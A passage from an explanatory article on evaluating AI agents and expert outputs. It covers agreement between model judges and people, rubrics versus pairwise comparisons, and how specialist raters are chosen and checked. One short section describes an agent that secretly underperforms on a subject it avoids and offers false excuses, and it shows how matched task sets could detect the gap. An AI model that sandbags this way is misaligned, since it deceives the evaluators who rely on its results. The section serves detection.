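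For three of the agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the runs, and a third student settled any disagreement. Kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88 for whether the agent had completed the task, but these figures don't cover the harder question of which step was the root cause of a failure. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot on physics solutions, annotators agreed far more often about the final answer than about the first false step, so high agreement on completion is a poor guide to agreement on the cause. Hu and colleagues' students may have done better than the physics annotators, because software had generated the tasks with the correct value at every step and had already compared each failed run with those values.

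### People and model judges

Two further studies compared people with model judges on conversational tasks. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that book rides for Chinese-speaking users. A panel of three model judges decided whether each run succeeded, and a person judged 75 of the runs again without seeing the panel's verdicts or the agents' names. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) gave agents 2,620 vague opening requests, each followed by two requests that depended on the conversation so far. People checked the model judge's verdicts on success and its scores for dialogue quality.

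| Study | Who judged | Agreement among people | Agreement between model judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pisupati and colleagues | 3 data scientists, 15 trajectories judged by all three | Alpha 0.78 | 88% on where an error was, 65% on where and why |
| Ma and colleagues | 3 developers of agents, 100 trajectories | Kappa 0.78 | 86% (kappa 0.71) |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 graduate students in AI | Kappa 0.77 to 0.88 | 94% of 80 tasks (kappa 0.82) |
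| Han and colleagues | 1 annotator, 75 trajectories | – | 91% (kappa 0.81) |
| Gholami and colleagues | Human annotators | – | Kappa 0.68 on success, 0.53 on quality |

The figures for Pisupati and colleagues' judges are from the strongest one. In roughly a quarter of its flags, that judge found a real error but explained it badly, which matters to a developer who reads the explanations to decide what to fix.

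Model judges that agree with specialists about equally often can still differ greatly in strictness. Ma and colleagues tried four on the same 100 trajectories, and each agreed with the specialists' majority verdict on 80% to 87% of them. The specialists passed 44 trajectories, while GPT-5.4 passed 28, Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 34, Gemini 3.0 Flash passed 46 and the open model Qwen 3.5 passed 51. An agent's score could nearly double depending on the judge. The ranking of agents hardly changed with different judges, so the choice of judge matters less for finding the best agent than for deciding whether an agent is good enough to use.

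Ma and colleagues chose Claude as their main judge because it wrongly failed runs more often than it wrongly passed them, which is the safer mistake. It failed 12 of the 44 runs that the specialists had passed, but passed only two of the 56 they had failed. The judge in Hu and colleagues' study disagreed with people on five tasks, all of which people had passed and the judge had failed.

In Han and colleagues' study, when all three models on the panel gave the same verdict, the human annotator agreed with it in 57 of 61 cases. When the panel split two to one, the annotator agreed with the majority in only 11 of 14. All seven disagreements between the annotator and the panel involved runs by the weaker half of the agents. These numbers are small, but having a person check the split verdicts takes little effort and should catch a disproportionate share of the mistakes.

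A good conversation is also weak evidence that an agent completed its task. In Gholami and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall score for dialogue quality but the second-worst success rate of nine agents, at 56.3%. It made few tool calls and wrote coherent answers, which raised its quality score whether or not the user got what they had asked for.

The success rate depends on what counts as one task. The best agent in that test, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of the individual requests but all three requests in 39.8% of the conversations. The model judge saw only the evidence from the current request, so it could wrongly mark down an agent for using information from earlier in the conversation. A person judging a follow-up request should therefore have the full record of the conversation.

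### What pass or fail leaves out

Two agents can complete the same task but give the customer very different experiences. In an example from Han and colleagues, a user wanted a ride from the airport and twice told the agent to handle it. The agent asked for the same address three times before booking the right car. A pass-or-fail check gives this run the same result as one that booked the car at once.

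To measure the difference, Han and colleagues had people compare pairs of successful runs and choose the more efficient one. From these choices, they fitted a score that starts at 1 and shrinks with every message to the user or tool call beyond the number that a human support agent typically needed:

score = 0.884^(extra tool calls) × 0.783^(extra messages)

A failed run scores 0. The airport run had one extra tool call and seven extra messages, so it scores about 0.16. People disliked an extra message about twice as much as an extra tool call, probably because they notice messages and because an extra search sometimes helps the agent respect the user's wishes. When two runs differed only in their tool calls, the score matched people's choices no better than chance. The formula counts searches without considering their purpose, so it doesn't measure whether they were worthwhile.

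Pass or fail also merges outcomes that call for different responses from a developer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench. All of them dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. Afterwards, each customer rated its success on a five-way scale:

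- no, because policy did not allow the request and the agent correctly explained this
- no, the task failed
- partially
- yes, the agent completed the task
- fully, beyond expectations

The first two options would both be "fail" on a pass/fail scale, though the first describes an agent that did its job. If a customer of the invented shop asked for a refund to a different card, the agent should refuse. The database would stay unchanged and the automatic check would pass the run, but a customer who could only answer yes or no might well say no.

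Customers' verdicts were almost unrelated to the results of the automatic check. Customers rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and about 67% of those that passed.

Neither verdict is fully reliable. The check requires an exact match with one goal state, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another acceptable way. Zhou and colleagues also cite later audits that found mistakes in this version of τ-bench. Customers can't see the database, and the woman with the coffee grinder would probably have answered yes, unaware that the agent had skipped a step that protects her. Customers can report whether they got what they wanted, but a rater with the policy and the log has to judge the rest.

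The difficulty of the task also depends on who plays the customer, which in most tests is a language model. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in as many as 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers were politer and gave more of the necessary details at the start. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A run that passes every layer therefore doesn't show how the agent would cope with a customer who writes only "need help with a return".

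### Passing the tests and getting merged

Programmers have used tests to check the end state automatically for decades. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model working on SWE-bench receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set, which should fail before the fix and pass after it, checks the end state. The second, which should pass both before and after, checks whether the patch broke anything else.

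Whether the project would accept the patch is a professional judgement made by its maintainers, who review proposed changes, known as pull requests or PRs, and merge the good ones into the main code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that measures the abilities of AI systems, put this question to four active maintainers of three projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The tests had passed 265 of these patches.

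Maintainers do not always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR used that figure as the ceiling, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than the test scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after the adjustment. Some did not solve the problem, and some broke other code that the tests did not cover. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests predictably missed this last group, because a program that runs correctly can still be hard for the next person to change.

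The tests rarely rejected valid patches in this sample. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular change. Such a test might require an exact error message and reject a correct patch that words it differently.

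METR's estimate applies to a particular situation. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems.

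The patches were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. In an earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's patches for 18 harder tasks, where the human versions averaged more than 500 lines. METR cautions against comparing the two studies directly, but a reviewer has far more to read and object to when a patch is 30 times as long.

### A shortfall that no single transcript shows

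All the methods so far assume that a rater who reads the record carefully enough will find the fault. That assumption would fail if an agent did worse work on one kind of task without disclosing it. For example, an agent might complete 16% of a set of hard coding tasks but only 10% of comparable tasks on a subject that its training has led it to avoid.

One transcript would give a rater little evidence of whether the agent was holding back, because the agent fails most items either way. Its chance of failing an item is 90% on the avoided subject and 84% on the others, so a single failure is only 1.07 times as likely when the agent is holding back. A false excuse in the transcript, such as a claim that a file was missing when it was there, would be better evidence if the rater knew the tools well enough to check it.

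To find the gap, an evaluator has to compare results on the two kinds of task. If the tasks were independent, the evaluator would need about 490 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The evaluator must also write the tasks in matched pairs before the agent starts, because transcripts from unrelated jobs differ in too many other ways.

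## Should specialists compare outputs or fill in a rubric, and how far do they agree?

A specialist can judge two outputs by saying which is better or by scoring each one against a rubric. Evaluators use both formats for specialist work and seldom explain their choice.

Unlike a bare preference, a rubric records what the rater judged. If a legal memo scores 70%, a developer can see which criteria it failed, and a second lawyer can check each mark. The evaluator can also give the criteria to a model judge, which can score thousands of memos without taking up more of the lawyers' time.

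Comparing outputs lets specialists use knowledge they could not have written down in advance. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) name analytical depth, persuasive force and strategic judgement as qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but find hard to list. Comparing may also be easier than scoring. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put a value on one alone. But a comparison doesn't show whether the better output is good enough to use.

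### Two memos with the same score

In an invented example, a café owner wants to leave her lease early. Two models each write her a memo, and a lawyer has drawn up five criteria for scoring the memos. A memo's score is the points it earns, after any deductions, divided by the most it could earn.

| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the last date for notice, 30 June | +8 | Yes | Yes |
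| Says how and where to deliver the notice | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that she must first pay all sums due | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Sets out the dates in a table | +2 | No | Yes |
| Includes material unrelated to her question | −2 | No | Yes |
| Total, out of a possible 20 | | 18 | 18 |

Both memos score 90%. But the café owner had also said she was refusing to pay a £400 cleaning bill from the landlord. Memo A tells her to pay it under protest before the break date, because the landlord could use any unpaid sum to argue that the lease continues. Memo B doesn't mention the bill. Every lawyer who reads both memos prefers A, because a client who followed B might owe five more years of rent.

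The lawyer could add a criterion about the bill, but only after thinking of it or reading a memo that mentions it, and the next client's case will have a different unresolved issue.

### HealthBench and the physicians behind it

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores answers to health questions in much the same way. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. A model's overall score is its average over all the conversations (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*).

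The scores are useful only if GPT-4.1 applies the criteria roughly as a physician would. To test this, 186 of the project's 262 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, usually two physicians to a case, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.36.

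GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The usual measure here is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met", which counts the rarer verdict as much as the common one. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 overall, while the physicians' agreement with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

A rubric can also require more than a good specialist would write. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese medical test of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Physicians from top-tier hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians judged that the answers met an average of 10.2 criteria, or 34%. The 11 AI models met between 40% and 52% on the whole test, although the software that graded them was stricter than physicians.

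The models may have given better advice, but a physician who writes three sentences with the one thing the patient needs to do will meet few of the 30 criteria, while a model that covers everything will meet many. ClinConsensus also weights all 30 criteria equally, so its scores don't reflect how serious each failure is, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

### GDPval and an hour per comparison

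OpenAI chose comparisons for *GDPval*, a test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which 220 are published. Each task comes with a deliverable made by a professional. Graders from the same occupation see the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, which they rank. Because model outputs are compared with a professional's work, a win means more than being the better of two bad outputs.

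The average comparison took more than an hour. OpenAI sampled three deliverables from each model for every task and had three graders judge each one, which made nine comparisons per model per task, or 1,980 per model over the 220 tasks. The graders could sometimes guess who had written a deliverable, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

The graders also explained their rankings in detail, which provided some of the information that a preference alone leaves out. OpenAI grouped these explanations and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions. In a further round, other experts rated GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. They judged the work catastrophic in about 3% of ratings and GPT-5's version better in roughly 23%.

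To measure agreement, OpenAI coded a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A grader who calls a tie counts as half agreeing with one who picks a winner. The experts' average agreement was 70.8%. By comparison, two graders who tossed coins and never called a tie would reach 50%, and two who picked among the three verdicts at random would reach 56%.

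OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, five points below the experts' rate of agreement with one another. The experts' rate was only 15 to 21 points above chance, so the grader achieved between two-thirds and three-quarters of their above-chance agreement. It agreed with them less on deliverables from OpenAI's own stronger models, and could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI still recommends human experts for this test.

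### JudgmentBench: the same lawyers, both formats

HealthBench and GDPval differ in too many ways to show which format works better. Yang and colleagues had the same 51 practising lawyers use both formats on the same set of tasks. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI.

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a test by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to write objections to a subpoena, and another is to work out when a set of warrants expires. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

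The researchers needed to know which output was better without relying on either format, so they deliberately produced outputs of different quality. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write each work product at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and the handling of ambiguity. They generated 50 versions for every task and level. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, alternating between the two formats from task to task. This gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

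| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is based on pooled judgements. For each task, the researchers ranked the three levels by average rubric score, or by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons, then measured how closely this ranking matched the intended one.

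Pooling judgements makes the gap between comparisons and rubrics look much larger. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. At 54%, the rate for rubrics, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. For an evaluator with only one specialist per item, the relevant gap is between single judgements, where comparisons lead by about 13 percentage points.

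The rubrics often failed to separate better outputs from worse ones. On a single criterion, the two received equal marks about 75% of the time, as in the first three rows for the café memos. Even between "excellent" and "intermediate" outputs, the better one earned more points in only 14.1% of these comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of 84 rubric items, 80% related to the six qualities that the researchers had varied, but most of those concerned completeness. A rubric with more criteria on judgement or nuance might have done better.

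### How much of the result is length?

The "excellent" outputs were also the longest. Picking the longer output in every pair would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The lawyers matched it in only 66.9% of comparisons, so they did not always pick the longer output, but length could still have swayed them.

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. They kept the excellent output from each pair and had the same model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs and preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

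A simple model can separate the two influences. Suppose that length adds L to the excellent output's chance of winning when it is longer and takes away L when it is shorter, while everything else about the output adds Q:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points. Q is 7.0 points, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 13.2. If both outputs were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of comparisons. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, though the researchers did not retest the rubrics with reversed lengths. A majority vote over 17 such comparisons would be right about 72% of the time, far below 93%.

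The test shows that most of the comparisons' success in the main experiment was associated with memo length, which an evaluator can measure without a lawyer. This does not prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and a weak memo may have improved when the model rewrote it at greater length.

The lawyers also worked fast. The median comparison took less than two minutes, but in half of the original pairs one output was longer than the other by roughly 600 words or more, and the extra words alone would take over two minutes to read. Each output appeared in two of a lawyer's three pairs, so some of the reading was already done, but two minutes is still too short to check the citations in a legal memo.

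### Whose idea of quality?

The intended order may also be wrong. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of experience matched it in 55.7% of their comparisons, while the three with three years or less matched it in 74.6%. These groups are tiny, and the senior lawyers may have been less careful, but they may also have disagreed with the researchers about what makes a good memo, for example because they prefer a short one. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used to check the levels, ranked the "excellent" output above the "good" one in only 69 of 100 pairs.

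The researchers also raised or lowered all six qualities together, so one output was meant to be better in every respect. Real outputs are often deep but imprecise, or thorough but unclear. In a follow-up using outputs with mixed strengths and weaknesses, GPT-5.4 still matched the intended order more often with comparisons (58%) than with rubrics (45%). No lawyers took part in the follow-up.

Comparisons also suit US commercial law, because much of a memo's value lies in emphasis and strategy. In medicine, one wrong dose can make an otherwise excellent answer dangerous. A rater who properly applies a rubric criterion naming the dose will catch the error, while one forming an overall impression of two long answers could overlook it.

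### Does specialist work need to leave preference behind?

JudgmentBench is evidence that specialist evaluation need not abandon pairwise preference, even though crowdworkers have missed false facts and favored confident style when giving their preferences. Lawyers who compared outputs recovered more of the intended order than lawyers who filled in expert-written rubrics, and took less than half the time. Yang and colleagues found the same advantage with all eight model judges they tried.

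The experiment doesn't justify relying on quick votes, though. Length influenced the lawyers much as style influences lay raters, and the comparisons measured only which output was better overall. GDPval uses the same basic format, but its graders spend over an hour on each comparison, open the files and explain their choice. How long specialists read and what they have to write down may matter as much as the format.

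Evaluators can also combine comparisons with rubrics. A comparison suits a question such as which of two strategies a client should receive, and a short rubric can cover the points an answer must get right. Yang and colleagues suggest that specialists could use the rubric to guide a comparison instead of adding up its points, but nobody in their study tried this.

### What a split verdict can mean

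Two qualified people may give different verdicts because one of them slipped, because they understood the criterion or the case differently, or because they hold different professional views. An evaluator can't identify the cause from the amount of disagreement. If every HealthBench physician knew the right verdict but slipped at random on 13% of cases, two of them would disagree on about 22.5% of cases, the observed rate. They would disagree just as often if nobody slipped but the profession was evenly divided on 45% of cases and agreed on the rest.

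Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign of careless or unusually strict raters in HealthBench. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven physicians who stood out reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

Good raters also make occasional mistakes, and the direct way to test for this is to show them the same item twice. No HealthBench physician judged a case twice, so it's unknown how much of the 81.8% comes from physicians who would have changed their own minds, though it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and gave the same diagnosis 53% of the time.

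Using more raters reduces errors from random slips. If each physician slips on 13% of cases, a majority of three is wrong on about 5%, and a majority of five on about 2%. An evaluator can save money through a form of adjudication, which means settling a disagreement with a further judgement, by asking a third physician only when the first two split. This gives the same verdicts as asking three physicians about every case, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, it takes an average of 2.2 physicians per case instead of three.

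Adding raters helps less when they interpret the question differently. Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench conversations by kind of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Where medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

Physicians did not disagree most where medicine is unsettled, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should say so. But if someone asks whether a painkiller is safe without giving an age or mentioning other drugs, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a frail patient on blood thinners. The remedy is to supply the missing facts, or to state in the criterion that the answer should ask for them. However, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better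 cases and criteria would leave most of it.

The ClinConsensus study found a similar problem with answers that imply something without stating it. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, separately graded the same 2,750 answers, with each group making 82,500 decisions. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 on answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 on answers by DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to plausible answers that left an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan implicit. Rubric writers can settle this by specifying whether an implied warning counts. Part of the difference between models may come from the graders, because the same physicians did not always grade every model.

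Sometimes a criterion is clear but wrong for the case. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, where the emergency number, available medicines and clinical guidelines differ. In one conversation about a cough syrup, a rubric with only the product's name changed would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese version's ingredients. Software graded with both the adapted rubric and a plain translation, and its verdicts differed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when it repeated the same grading.

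The ranking of the 18 models hardly changed, so a stable leaderboard is poor evidence that its criteria are sound. Physicians who reviewed the adapted rubrics objected mostly to medical inaccuracies, unclear wording, point weights and structural problems, such as duplicates and criteria that combined several requirements. Even after this review, two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of 911 judgements about whether answers met the criteria (kappa 0.51).

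### Three psychiatrists who meant what they said

**Differences of professional opinion** can remain even when instructions are clear. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. After practising together and discussing their differences for 90 minutes, they scored the answers on eight five-point scales, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written each one.

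The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings was only 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. The ratings diverged most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a bad answer could do the most damage, and least on answers about attention deficit disorder.

The disagreement followed a pattern that random slips would not produce. One psychiatrist gave higher scores than another in 52% of comparisons and lower scores in 15%. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, the stricter of the two gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the more lenient one gave a 4.

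The psychiatrists explained their ratings in interviews. The lenient one looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and thought an answer had respected its limits if it recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The strict one gave a high mark only when the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, because the model has no information about how isolated the user is or what help they can get. A third cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat.

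Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion could resolve this disagreement, since someone would have to give up a defensible view of good care. That seems right for the three outlooks, but perhaps too pessimistic about the boundaries scale. An evaluator could split that scale into two questions, whether the answer includes a reminder that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The two psychiatrists would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about how much weight the reminder deserves, but an evaluator can publish its weights for readers to dispute.

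When psychiatrists' views really differ, averaging their scores hides the disagreement. A 2 and a 4 become a 3, which neither psychiatrist thinks the answer deserves. Jafari and colleagues recommend that raters state their clinical outlook before they begin, and that evaluators report scores for each outlook and treat wide disagreement as a reason for human review. Their evidence comes from only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, who rated each answer once. That is enough to show that such disagreement exists, but not how common each outlook is in the profession.

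### How many specialists to ask

How many raters each item needs depends on what the evaluator wants to report. Korn and Welty simulated budgets of 100 to 50,000 items and one to 500 raters per item. They found that rating more items helps more than adding raters when the aim is to know how often a model matches the majority verdict, but only adding raters per item helps capture the range of opinion. With the right split between items and raters, about 1,000 ratings could be enough, for example two raters for each of 500 items or 20 for each of 50. At GDPval's pace, 1,000 ratings would take professionals more than 1,000 hours.

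For ratings on a scale, a standard formula estimates how reliable an average becomes. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Pooled over all eight scales, a single psychiatrist's reliability was about 0.27. The formula gives 0.53 for the average of three psychiatrists, which matches what Jafari and colleagues measured. Reaching a conventional target of 0.8 would take 11 psychiatrists, or 42 on the boundaries scale, where a single psychiatrist's reliability was 0.087.

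The average rating from those 42 psychiatrists would be stable, and another 42 could roughly reproduce it. But it would combine those who require a reminder that the user is talking to an AI with those who don't. A developer deciding whether to add the reminder would learn more from how many psychiatrists took each side.

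## How are specialist raters chosen, paid and supervised?

After deciding how many specialists to ask, an evaluator has to find them, check that they know the subject and make sure they apply that knowledge to every item. Evaluators accept several kinds of evidence of competence, but none is conclusive.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Degree or licence | The person once passed examinations in the field | Whether they know the subfield, and whether their knowledge is current |
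| Self-report | The person ticked a box | Whether they understood the box as the evaluator meant it |
| Interview | They can talk about the work | Whether they can find a fault in someone else's work |
| Test items with known answers | They judged items like these correctly | How they do on other kinds of item, or when they get tired |
| Track record | Others have accepted their work | Whether they are as good at checking as at doing |
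| Nomination by peers | People in the field trust their judgement | Whether the nominators chose people who think as they do |

Most credentials also cover a wider field than their holders know well. American dermatologists and kidney specialists hold the same kind of state medical licence, so either could count as a physician in a study of health answers. But a dermatologist who last prescribed metformin during training may still use the old creatinine limit and approve the faulty answer about the 82-year-old mother. Asking what kinds of case a person handled in the past year takes little effort, and an evaluator can probably learn more from the reply than from the licence.

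A track record in a subject doesn't guarantee skill at checking. The published researchers in Huang and colleagues' study missed many planted errors in their own fields, whereas METR's maintainers review other people's code as part of their ordinary work. First Proof chose raters by nomination, which may be the only practical method when just a few dozen people in the world can follow a proof.

### What ticking a box is worth

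*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared raters who claimed expertise with raters who did not. Raters read Reddit comments containing the word "they" and decided whether it meant several people, anyone of a certain kind (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person. Hartmann labelled 174 comments and checked the scheme with a colleague who knew linguistics; their agreement had a kappa of 0.83. Each of 73 people then judged 48 comments.

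| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who claimed skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers who made no such claim | 25 | 69.0% |
| Students recruited at the university | 7 | 80.8% |

The claim of expertise made no difference. The crowdworkers probably made it honestly. They came from Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. The only comparable category there was "English literature", and a native speaker who writes well could choose "English language" without having studied linguistics. The students had done well in linguistics classes, and nearly all spoke English as a second language.

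The study is weaker evidence that local recruitment works. It included only seven students, their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), and two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. Individuals also differed more than the groups did. The best student scored 95.7% and the next best person 89.6%, so an evaluator would learn more by testing each applicant than by sorting them into groups.

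### How many test items are enough?

Suppose an evaluator wants raters who are right 90% of the time, but most applicants are right 70% of the time. The evaluator gives everyone 20 items with known answers and accepts those who get at least 17 right. About 87% of the stronger applicants pass, as do about 11% of the weaker ones. If only one applicant in ten is strong, weak applicants still make up just over half of those who pass, because so many more of them applied. Giving those who pass a second test with 20 new items would raise the share of strong raters to about 88%, but the two tests together would reject about a quarter of the strong applicants.

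Hartmann used far fewer items, only four among each person's 48 comments. People could settle these four only by opening the original Reddit thread, so the items checked whether they were paying attention. Hartmann excluded people who scored below chance on them and kept the better half of the rest. With three possible answers, someone guessing would get at least two of the four right, and avoid that exclusion, about 41% of the time.

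The filter kept 18 of the 41 crowdworkers who claimed expertise but only two of the seven students. The 20 people it kept averaged 78.5%, less than the seven students averaged before filtering. Four items are evidently too few to identify good raters, though they may catch someone who is not reading at all.

Screening after the work also costs money, because the evaluator has already paid everyone. The crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 comments, or $93.33 when Hartmann counted only the people the filter kept. The students cost $68.75 including the five whom the filter dropped, and would have cost about $241 if only those it kept were counted.

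### Keeping raters accurate once they start

Before the real work, raters calibrate by judging the same few items separately, comparing their verdicts, discussing the differences and revising the instructions where these caused the trouble. Calibration can't be relied on to produce agreement, since Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did this and still disagreed widely, but it does expose faults in the instructions early. Hartmann's instructions listed "everyone" and "no one" as plural but also defined statements about all members of a group as generic, and many raters followed the definition. Accepting their answers on the three affected comments would have raised the selected group's accuracy by about one point. Hartmann notes that in a normal project the raters might have asked which rule to follow.

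After raters pass the entrance test, evaluators mix hidden test items into their ordinary work, because raters may later get bored or hurried. If one rating in ten is a test item, the bill rises by about 11%. A specialist also has to establish the correct answer to each test item, and evaluators have to keep writing new items because raters who talk to each other will eventually recognise the old ones.

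A second review works best when the reviewer doesn't see the first verdict. If two raters each independently miss 20% of faults, both will miss only 4%. A reviewer who knows that a colleague passed the work is likely to check it less carefully. Some commercial projects use separate review teams. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, uses invented cases to write tasks for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and grade AI. According to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, another team then reviews the model's answers.

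Some raters have a model do the judging and submit its verdict as their own. A Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in January 2026. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly for this reason. An evaluator who doesn't detect the practice pays specialist rates for a model's judgments, which can't show how well a model judge agrees with people.

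Without monitoring raters' screens, evaluators can check for copied AI verdicts by planting items that a popular model is known to judge wrongly. With ten such items, a rater who is right 85% of the time would get six or more wrong only about once in 700 attempts, whereas a rater pasting in that model's verdicts would get nearly all of them wrong. The test is less conclusive in practice, because items that mislead a model may also mislead people, and a rater could be using a different model.

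Any such check will sometimes flag an honest rater. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 raters, that would be 300 people, some of whom might lose pay they had earned. An evaluator should therefore have a person review flagged work before acting on it.

### Interviews run by software

Applicants to Mercor first talk to an AI interviewer on camera. When Kozak described a case she had handled, the program asked about the parent involved, a probing question of the kind her human supervisors used to ask. Such questions are a reasonable test of whether someone has done the job. Bianet, an independent Turkish news site, reported in October 2026 that interview programs on such platforms also analyse pacing, enunciation and filler words such as "um" to judge how logically a candidate thinks. Fluent speech is weak evidence of knowledge, and this method may count against specialists who speak English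 as a second or third language. Hartmann's most accurate group consisted almost entirely of second-language speakers.

Mercor says that it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that its interview picks the right people. Only a small percentage of applicants have to share their screens, so most could probably read out answers written by an AI model.

The person who passed the checks may not be the one who does the work. Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* says that the platform, which is owned by the data company Scale AI, asks for an identity document. But AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group whose organiser offered "verified Outlier accounts" from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. In such deals, the account's owner and its user split the wage. AlgorithmWatch found no sign that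 the group had an official link to the company. Repeating occasional test items during the work, along with a live video check, would make such sharing harder.

### The market turns to specialists

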